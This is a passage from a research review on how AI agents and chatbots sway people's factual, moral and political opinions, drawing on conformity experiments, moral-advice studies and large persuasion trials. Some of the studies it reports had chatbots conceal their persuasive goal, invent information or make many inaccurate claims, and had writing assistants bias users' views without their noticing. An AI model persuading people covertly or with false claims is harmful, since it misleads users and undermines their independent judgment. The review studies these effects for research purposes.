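*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used three GPT-4o agents that argued for their positions in a group chat, whereas the Heidelberg bots gave only answers. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, each discussed one value question, such as whether customers must always leave a tip in a restaurant, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". They rated their opinion from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages.

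For some participants, all three agents argued against their initial opinion throughout. For others, one agent opposed them and two agreed. In a third condition, the agents began with this split, but the two that agreed changed sides in the third and fourth rounds. The table shows how far people's opinions moved from their starting point in either direction, averaged over the four later ratings, according to the paper's model. It also shows how many people were on the other side at least once.

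| Agents | Points moved: value | Points moved: fact | Changed sides: value | Changed sides: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 11 | 31 | 12% | 46% |
| One opposed | 11 | 24 | 9% | 26% |
| Opposition spread | 11 | 18 | 9% | 37% |

People shifted their answers to factual questions most when they faced a unanimous majority. On value questions, they shifted by almost the same amount whatever the agents did. The number of people who changed sides did not differ significantly between conditions for either kind of question.

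However, how far people's answers moved doesn't show whether they moved towards the opposing agents. When all three agents disagreed with participants about a fact, 24 per cent of participants moved steadily towards the agents, 17 per cent moved steadily away, and the rest went back and forth. The model's estimate of the average movement towards the opposing view was 12 points with three opponents and 13 with one. So three opponents made people's answers change more than one opponent did, but apparently didn't persuade more people.

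On value questions, the direction in which people moved faintly suggests that unanimous agents had some influence, although the distances alone do not show it. People who faced three opponents moved an average of 4 points towards them, while those in the other two conditions became an average of 2 and 5 points more committed to their own view. However, Lee and Lee found no reliable difference between conditions at any single rating after correcting for the number of comparisons.

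The experiment had no condition without agents, so it can't show how much the agents affected value opinions overall. People might have moved their sliders by 11 points just because they were asked five times, or the agents' arguments might have had the same effect in all three conditions. Participants reported no more pressure to answer against their beliefs when all three agents opposed them, which suggests that the majority's effect on factual answers wasn't mainly normative.

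Arguments may explain much of the difference between facts and values. An agent can point out that koalas are marsupials, but it has no equally decisive argument about tipping. One participant who switched answers on the factual question said the agents "quoted exact years and definitions". The agents' positions were also based on the participant's first answer, so those that opposed it were right whenever it was wrong. Some participants who changed their minds about facts were therefore probably persuaded, and reasonably so.

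### What the two experiments allow

In both experiments, people changed their answers less on value questions than on factual ones when machines disagreed with them. The bots gave no reasons, while the chatbots gave many, and the two teams measured change differently, so the pattern probably isn't due to a quirk of either design.

People may have resisted on value questions mainly because they were surer of their own answers, rather than because such questions lack right answers. Many participants probably had to guess at the factual questions. Someone who has no idea which country a cape is in has little basis for disagreeing with three bots, while someone asked about tipping can consult her own preferences. In the experiments with easy lines, adults could see the answer to a factual question, and they resisted robots even more firmly. An experimenter could test this explanation by choosing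 factual and value questions on which people start out equally confident.

The argument about machines also predicted that their influence would fall further behind people's on values than on facts. Neither experiment can test this prediction, because neither included a human group. In Bern, human confederates swayed political opinions about as much as line judgments, while the Heidelberg bots swayed quiz answers far more than opinions. The factual questions alone could explain this contrast, because the Bern participants could see the lines, while the Heidelberg participants often didn't know the quiz answers. The contrast therefore doesn't establish that people have some influence over opinions that machines lack.

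The results also do not show that machines have no influence on opinions about values. The shift in policy opinions in Heidelberg is hard to explain unless the bots played some part, though its size is uncertain. Lee and Lee's finding on values is compatible with a modest effect, since only 41 people faced a unanimous majority and the 95 per cent interval for the share who changed sides runs from 5 to 26 per cent.

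The choice of topics also limits what the results can show. Lee and Lee deliberately picked topics on which people were unlikely to hold extreme opinions. The Heidelberg statements were closer to real political disputes, but there were only six, and 85 per cent of participants leaned left. People may defend a moral conviction much harder than a view on tipping. Paruzel-Czachura asks whether people would change their minds about abortion after hearing actors declare the opposite view, and neither experiment with machines comes close to answering that.

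## Moral advice from machines

The Heidelberg bots and Lee and Lee's chatbots discussed fairly mild value questions, such as whether customers must leave a tip. Other researchers have asked about harder choices, including whether to kill one person to save several. People tend to say that machines should have no part in such decisions, but many follow a machine's advice on a particular case.

### What people say they want

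Researchers usually cite a series of experiments by Bigman and Gray (2018) for the objection to machines making moral decisions. According to *Robo-investment aversion*, they found that people think humans should make decisions with a moral component, including some medical and military ones. Unlike Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, people in these experiments objected without first seeing the machine make a mistake. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes the finding more narrowly, as an aversion to machines making decisions about life and death.

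Gogoll and Uhl found a similar reluctance when only money was at stake. *Hiding Behind Machines* reports that participants in their laboratory experiment strongly disliked delegating a task to an algorithm if the outcome affected someone else.

Both pairs of researchers asked who should make the decision. People who object to a machine deciding might still accept its advice, since they can ignore it. Myers and Everett (2025) asked about advisers instead in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, which reports four studies with 2,604 people in total.

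In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people hiding in a cellar. They gave their own opinion, then read a recommendation and a one-sentence reason from either an AI or a human adviser. Some advisers gave a utilitarian answer, based on an act's consequences, which here meant favouring killing one person to save more. Others gave a deontological answer, based on duties such as the duty not to kill.

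People trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI for other issues and more inclined to blame someone who followed its advice. The differences were modest, but they recurred in a second study with 1,030 people and remained when Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. People who agreed with the AI were also less likely than those who agreed with the human to expect to agree next time.

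Participants also trusted both human and AI advisers less if the advice was to kill someone as a means to save others. But they were less surprised to hear utilitarian advice from an AI than from a human. Once Myers and Everett controlled for participants' own opinions, recommending such a killing reduced trust in the AI less than it reduced trust in the human.

In these two studies, participants gave their own opinion only before they saw the advice, so the results show how much they trusted the advisers but not whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

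### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested the effect of such advice with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the stranger.

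In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers on each side. A week later, 1,851 Americans each read one of the six answers and then judged one of two such dilemmas. Half of the participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot", and the other half that it came from a moral adviser.

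The advice shifted judgments on both dilemmas, whichever source it supposedly came from. On the bridge dilemma, it determined which side the majority took. After ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 63 per cent of people said it was right to push the stranger, compared with 25 per cent after it argued against.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports a second experiment by the same team, which used only the bridge dilemma. By then, May 2023, ChatGPT had begun to recognise the trolley problem and no longer took sides, so the team reused two of its old answers. They also removed the reasons for the recommendation from half of the transcripts. The table gives the percentage of people in both experiments who said it was right to push the stranger.

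| Advice and supposed source | Advised to sacrifice one | Advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with reasons: moral adviser | 72 | 17 | 55 |
| 2022, with reasons: ChatGPT | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| 2023, with reasons: moral adviser | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| 2023, with reasons: ChatGPT | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| 2023, no reasons: moral adviser | 78 | 19 | 59 |
| 2023, no reasons: ChatGPT | 77 | 23 | 54 |

Removing the reasons made no significant difference. The researchers also concluded that the source made almost no difference, but the advice had a smaller effect when it was attributed to ChatGPT in all three comparisons. In the first, the difference just missed statistical significance (p = .054). If the groups within each experiment were equal in size, pooling the three comparisons gives a difference of about 11 percentage points (95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 19). Naming ChatGPT as the source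 probably weakened the advice somewhat, as one would expect if people trusted it less, but the advice still had a large effect.

These figures probably exaggerate how much such advice would sway people in general. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers analysed only the 767 participants (41 per cent) who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who hadn't taken in the advice could hardly follow it, so the effect on everyone who saw it must have been smaller. The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so the data can't show whether advice for the sacrifice swayed people more than advice against it.

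### Whether people notice the influence

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 per cent said yes. On the bridge dilemma, opposite advice from ChatGPT produced a gap of 38 percentage points between two groups. If nobody reacted against the advice, it changed the answers of about 19 per cent of people in each group on average. That is close to the 20 per cent who said they would have judged differently, so the participants' answers don't show that they underestimated the advice's effect.

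Better evidence comes from who gave that reply. The researchers used the replies to work out how each person thought they would have judged without advice. If people had recognised the advice's influence correctly, these imagined judgments would have been the same on average whichever advice people had read. Instead, the imagined judgments still leaned towards the advice in both dilemmas and for both sources, usually about as much as the real ones did. So the people who said they would have judged differently can't have been mainly those the advice had influenced.

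Participants were less confident about other people. Only 67 per cent thought the others in the study would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 per cent considered themselves more ethical than the rest.

### Newer models and everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary problems than the trolley dilemma, ones that someone might plausibly take to a chatbot. They had GPT-4o, a later model than the one that wrote the trolley advice, write four sentences of advice for each problem. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote one answer in favour of keeping the promise and another in favour of taking the money.

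In the first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas with advice that supposedly came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but his advice wasn't significantly more persuasive. The study was too small to show that the two were equally persuasive, because the results are compatible with either having an effect roughly 10 points larger than the other's.

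In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own and saw its answer to a third. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions, which made it give useless advice to half of the participants. When one of them asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. After their own two questions, people rated the quality of this version's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the normal version.

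All participants then saw one of the earlier pieces of advice, about the laptop or a used car, presented as if AdviceAI had just written it. They had already judged the same dilemma at the start. The change in their judgments differed by 24 points depending on which side the advice took with the normal chatbot, and by 29 points with the useless one. The two figures are not significantly different. Ratings of the useless chatbot also recovered to about zero after this one sensible answer.

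Participants seem to have judged the advice itself and largely disregarded the chatbot's record. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people relied much less on a chatbot after learning that it had been wrong about science and logic. But AdviceAI's mistakes were so obvious that participants may have expected to recognise the next one themselves. The researchers had also chosen the laptop and car dilemmas because GPT-4o's advice had clearly changed judgments about them in the first study. It had done so significantly for only three of the six dilemmas, so advice on a typical dilemma might have less effect.

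In the third study, with 663 people, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. It gave good reasons, absurd ones (laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated) or none, only a neutral restatement of the problem. People became about 7 points more selfish when it gave no reasons. With good reasons, the increase works out at about 10 points, which is not significantly different from the increase with no reasons. When the reasons were absurd, people became 7 points more altruistic.

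Other researchers have found that machine and human advice on moral questions have similar effects. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's. It did not sway every decision, especially not those based on negative emotions. A dissertation by Wolff describes four studies that found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. In the last one, participants first decided alone, then often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they had favoured sacrificing one person to save others.

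### Distrust and influence together

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) measured both trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still adjusted their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

This is less contradictory than it looks. People may want humans to make moral decisions and still find a machine's opinion useful, just as they accept an algorithm's forecast more readily when they can adjust it. They also trust AI advisers only modestly less than human ones, so we would expect AI advice to have only modestly less influence. Taken together, the trolley experiments suggest a difference of about that size, which the smaller studies could easily have missed.

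Trust in the adviser may also have little to do with whether people follow a particular piece of advice. Ikeda found that people who worried more about making a wrong decision were more easily influenced by both experts and AI, but their susceptibility wasn't related to their trust in AI. In Wolff's last study, people who found the advice helpful were more likely to revise their decisions.

People facing a painful choice may also welcome any advice that settles it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* offers this interpretation, which would explain why a bare recommendation worked as well as one with reasons. In that experiment, people who followed advice attributed to ChatGPT considered its source less of a moral authority, but the advice more plausible, than people who followed identical advice attributed to a moral adviser. The paper suggests that people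 may have made their choice first and justified it afterwards. But only those who followed the advice gave these ratings. If some people demanded more of ChatGPT before following it, a larger share of its followers would be people who found the advice convincing.

These cases were also hypothetical, so participants neither gained nor lost anything by following bad advice. The laptop dilemma is about keeping a promise at a cost of $100, but participants never had to give up the money. Leib and colleagues (2024) studied advice and dishonesty more directly, and the same paper lists their work among studies that found neither aversion to machine advice nor a preference for it. Real consequences might still reduce a machine's influence, as they seemed to among Liel and Zalmanson's workers.

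### Six people or one machine

A single adviser exerts little social pressure. In the preprint *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared a machine with a unanimous group of people. They adapted Asch's method to moral dilemmas, as Kundu and Cummins had done. The team works at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank.

The 165 participants, with an average age of 28, judged 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. In one, a firefighter can save five children only by breaking a window and knocking a man off the ledge outside. Participants rated each act from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). Each of the four groups had about 40 people, and the control group judged the dilemmas without hearing anyone else's answers.

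People in the human group joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answers. The participant spoke after four of them. In the two AI groups, participants heard a synthesised voice that supposedly belonged to an autonomous AI system analysing the same dilemmas, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings. One group heard only the AI's answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning, for example that one option would save more lives. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the confederates or the AI gave an answer that most people would reject. Participants in all three groups said their answer aloud and then entered it on an individual form.

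Venerina and colleagues scored conformity by how far each person's answers were from a set of "predicted" answers, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.12 for the human group, 1.23 for the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 for the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the two AI groups was significant (p = .001), but the difference between the human group and the AI with reasons was not (p = .60). The researchers concluded that an AI that explains its answers can influence moral judgments about as much as a human majority.

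In the human group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed sharply from what the person wrote on the form, compared with 2.6 per cent when the AI gave reasons and 0.8 per cent when it didn't. The researchers interpret this as public compliance in the human group and private acceptance in the group that heard the AI's reasons.

Interviews with about 20 people from each group were consistent with these results. Some in the human group mentioned anxiety and a fear of being judged. Several who had heard only the AI's answers called it soulless or not yet fully trained, and one asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." People who had also heard its reasons were more likely to describe it as knowledgeable about ethics, and some said it had guided them but they had made the final decision themselves.

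### Problems with the Moscow experiment

The largest problem is that the paper describes its measure of conformity in two incompatible ways. One passage defines it as the share of the 12 critical dilemmas on which a participant gave the same unpopular answer as the group or the AI. The reported scores instead measure distance from the predicted answers, which supposedly came from the control group. But the researchers scripted the group's and the AI's answers to contradict the control group's, so a participant who stayed close to the control group's answers had resisted the pressure. Read literally, the scores mean that the AI without reasons had the most influence and the six people had the least.

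The predicted answers were more likely the scripted ones because, according to the interviews, people easily dismissed the AI that gave no reasons. If so, the human group's score must come from its spoken answers, since people wrote down something quite different. One AI that gave reasons would then have changed what people said about as much as six people did, and possibly changed what they thought more than the six people did.

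Even on that reading, the data don't show that the two were equally influential. The scores of the human group and the AI-with-reasons group differ by 0.11, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.40. The top of that range is larger than the effect that giving reasons had on the AI's influence. The statistical test of conformity also left out the control group, so it can't show how far any of the three groups moved from what people would have said on their own.

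It is also unclear which moral view the voices expressed. The methods section describes the scripted answers as deontological and contrary to the outlook of Russians, who are supposedly less utilitarian than others, but deontological answers would suit such a population. The sample reason, about saving more lives, is utilitarian. One interviewee complained that the machine simply calculated how many people to save, and according to the discussion section, the AI's reasoning pushed people towards utilitarian decisions. Myers and Everett found that people are less surprised by utilitarian advice from an AI than from a human, so a utilitarian script may have seemed more natural from the machine than from the confederates.

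The groups also differed in too many ways at once. The human group had six people, who appeared as faces on a screen and gave no reasons, while the AI was a single voice. The experiment would have needed people who gave the same reasons as the AI to test whether reasons make a machine as influential as people, and a single human adviser to test whether a machine's opinion counts for as much as a person's.

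The comparison between the two AI groups is easier to interpret, since they differed only in whether the voice gave reasons. Its result conflicts with the British and American experiments, where recommendations were as influential without reasons as with them. Repetition may explain the difference. Participants in those experiments saw one recommendation without reasons, while those in Moscow heard the machine give unpopular answers to 12 dilemmas about life and death. If people follow advice unless something seems wrong with it, as Landes and colleagues suggest, a machine that keeps endorsing shocking acts without giving reasons would soon lose its influence.

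The forms are weaker evidence of private acceptance than they seem. People who heard only the AI's answers almost always wrote the same answers they had given aloud, and according to the researchers they had mostly kept to their own opinion. A match between spoken and written answers therefore doesn't show that a person agreed with the machine. People in the AI groups also had no peers to placate by saying something they didn't believe.

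The human group's 56 per cent is surprisingly high. If it refers to all 18 dilemmas, and people had a reason to hide their opinion only on the 12 critical ones, their spoken and written answers must have differed on 84 per cent of those. That is far higher than the rate of yielding in Asch's experiments or in the Zoom experiment on moral dilemmas. Some participants in Moscow may have thought they were meant to give the group's answer aloud and their own in writing.

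Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning may change attitudes even after the conversation ends. But participants filled in the form moments after hearing the AI and answering aloud, so they may have repeated their spoken answers. The researchers did not ask them about the same dilemmas again a week later, without the voice.

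## Deference to the source or persuasion by the argument

If people still hold a view a week after the adviser has gone, they have probably accepted it privately, but asking them later doesn't show why they accepted it. If the adviser was a chatbot that argued for its position, they may have deferred to the machine or been persuaded by its reasons.

Suppose a message moves people R points because of its reasons and D points because it comes from an AI. An ordinary persuasion experiment measures only the total, R + D. Researchers can attribute the same message to a human expert, but this measures only how much more people defer to one source than to the other. If the message moves people 10 points whichever source is named, its reasons might account for all 10, or for only 2, with equal deference to both sources accounting for the other 8. Showing people the AI's conclusion without its reasons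 measures D more directly, as long as the two effects are additive.

### The same message under different labels

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, attributed to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to no one.

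The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label (95 per cent interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label (−1.73 to 1.96). Among people who believed the label, the difference between the AI and human labels was larger, at 1.82 points, but not quite statistically significant (p = .063). An AI label might therefore make a message slightly less persuasive than a human expert label would, but most of the effect remains.

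People who saw no label moved just as far as those who saw one, which helps rule out that people deferred equally to both experts. But the researchers had asked GPT-4o to use expert endorsement as well as evidence, so readers could still have deferred to authorities mentioned in the text. Gallegos and colleagues also point out in the 2026 journal version that both labels called the source an expert, and that a plainer or more sceptical AI label might have a different effect.

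Labels made no significant difference in conversation either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, whether the researchers had described the partner as an AI or as an "expert". The "expert" description did not convince everyone. In comments afterwards, 45 per cent of that group clearly referred to a human, while 21 per cent suspected an AI.

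Some studies of health information have found that people are less persuaded when they think the source is an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell more among the study's 554 participants when they thought they were talking to a human. It also describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this.

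In the newest of these experiments, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), about 1,500 British adults talked to a live chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated. The experiment could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. However, 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, so the notice added almost no information. The experiment is a good test of a labelling rule, but it can't show how much people deferred to the chatbot.

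Logg and colleagues' participants relied more on a number when it was labelled as an algorithm's, but none of these experiments found a similar advantage. People judging an estimate of someone's weight have only its source to go on, whereas readers of a policy message can also consider its content.

### The source without its reasons

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss the evidence for their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect was still there two months later. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, varied how the AI argued. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without presenting counterevidence, though it could still use other means of persuasion.

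On moral dilemmas, by contrast, British and American participants followed recommendations about as readily without reasons as with them. One plausible explanation is that a believer in a conspiracy theory already has a view and evidence that seems to support it, while someone facing a trolley problem may be undecided. If so, people defer most when they have no firm answer of their own, as in the experiments on facts.

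The large experiments on political persuasion mostly compare one kind of argument with another, rather than with a verdict given without reasons, so they give less direct evidence about deference. They do show which features of a conversation change people's opinions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

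A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. The most effective of eight strategies was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values moved people less than the simple instruction did.

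Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. If people had adopted the chatbot's position just because it came from an AI, the number of claims should have mattered much less. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so other features of the conversations may explain some of the claims' apparent influence.

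### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without learning which. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on ten British policies, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

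| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

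The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also made the AI seem more human, but the loss of information better explains the limit's effect. Ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, more than any other rating changed. Some people may have recognised the unrestricted version as a machine from its speed, without being told, and deferred to it for that reason, but the label experiments give little reason to think that being recognised as an AI helps.

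It is less clear why more claims persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to the listener. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong instead of weighing each argument, much as Asch's students responded to the number of people who agreed.

The advantage also held when people made a small decision about real money. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to an AI about the charity gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

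Much of the change in opinion was temporary. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months later, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

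If the effect had shrunk by 60 per cent every month, only about 1 per cent of it would have been left after five months (0.4⁵). The remaining 1.9 points suggest that the decline slows, although the two studies used different models and issues. Even a small effect after so long is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But it doesn't show that the reasons persuaded people, because they can remember a conclusion after forgetting the argument for it.

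### Taking the facts on trust

An argument made of facts still depends partly on its source. Someone who reads a chatbot's claim that a policy cut hospital waiting times by a fifth can judge whether this is a good reason to support the policy. But she usually can't check the figure during the conversation, so she has to decide whether to believe the chatbot.

People seem to make this decision poorly. In the 2025 study, automated fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate. The instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 per cent with others. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to invent information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test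 of how false claims affect persuasion.

The 2026 conversations offer better evidence. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

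If people accept such claims on trust, telling them that the source has a motive should make the argument less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this with a third group, who saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points instead of 13.1. They found the conversation more manipulative and reported arguing back more, but were not significantly angrier.

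DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instead cast doubt on the source's neutrality. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, but by only 0.86 among people who had first read a strongly worded message that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The message thus reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (interval 16 to 40). It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34 to 22 per cent.

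Who is speaking, and why, can therefore matter a great deal even when the word "AI" makes no difference. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the original effect was deference, because a warning may leave some trust in place and may also give people a new reason to resist. After the strongest warning, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants wrote more and argued more. Since a chatbot responds to what people write, its replies may have differed too.

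### Suggestions from a writing assistant

A machine can also influence opinions without giving advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. As they wrote, some of them got text suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The researchers then surveyed the writers' attitudes and had 500 other people judge the opinions in the posts.

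Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this with two experiments on 2,582 people. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

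Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 12.5 points out of 100, about the same shift a chatbot produces by arguing openly. The figure comes from a news summary, and the topics and comparison groups differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their own attitudes. Warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote didn't prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had more influence than ready-made arguments that people read.

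One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing an opinion down, even if a machine supplied some of the words. This explanation is incomplete if, as Particle.news reports, attitudes also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text. The suggestions may instead determine which considerations come to mind. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant evaluate and develop the ideas it presents instead of searching their memories for their own. Someone whose assistant keeps mentioning wrongful convictions may write and think about them without ever considering the arguments for the death penalty.

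The failure of the warnings also suggests that trust in the assistant was not the main cause. Information about a chatbot's motives or bias cut its influence by a quarter to a half, but warnings about the writing assistant made no meaningful difference. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people exactly which position the chatbot would defend, while a general caution about AI bias gives a writer much less to watch for.

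### Which of these effects are deference

The measures used in Asch-style and advice-taking experiments don't distinguish deference from persuasion when the source also argues. Suppose a man starts at 50 on a policy scale and moves 12.6 points towards a chatbot that argues for 100. His weight of advice is 12.6/50, or 0.25. This is close to the average weight of 0.23 that the Heidelberg students gave to three bots that offered no reasons, but he may have moved because of the arguments.

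People who follow a recommendation on a moral dilemma when it comes without reasons are showing deference in the older sense. The effect of AI on conspiracy beliefs isn't deference in that sense, because it disappears when the AI doesn't present counterevidence. A writing assistant's influence is neither deference in that sense nor ordinary persuasion, because many users never notice that the assistant favours an answer, and nobody gives them an argument to accept or reject.

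Conversations about policy mix persuasion with deference on matters of fact. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver who wants fewer road deaths that lower speed limits would reduce them by a fifth, and he comes to support the lower limits. He has taken the figure on trust, as a participant in an advice experiment might, but he hasn't let the chatbot decide how to weigh lives against faster journeys. To test whether people defer on that question too, an experimenter would have to give everyone the same agreed facts and have the chatbot add only its verdict.
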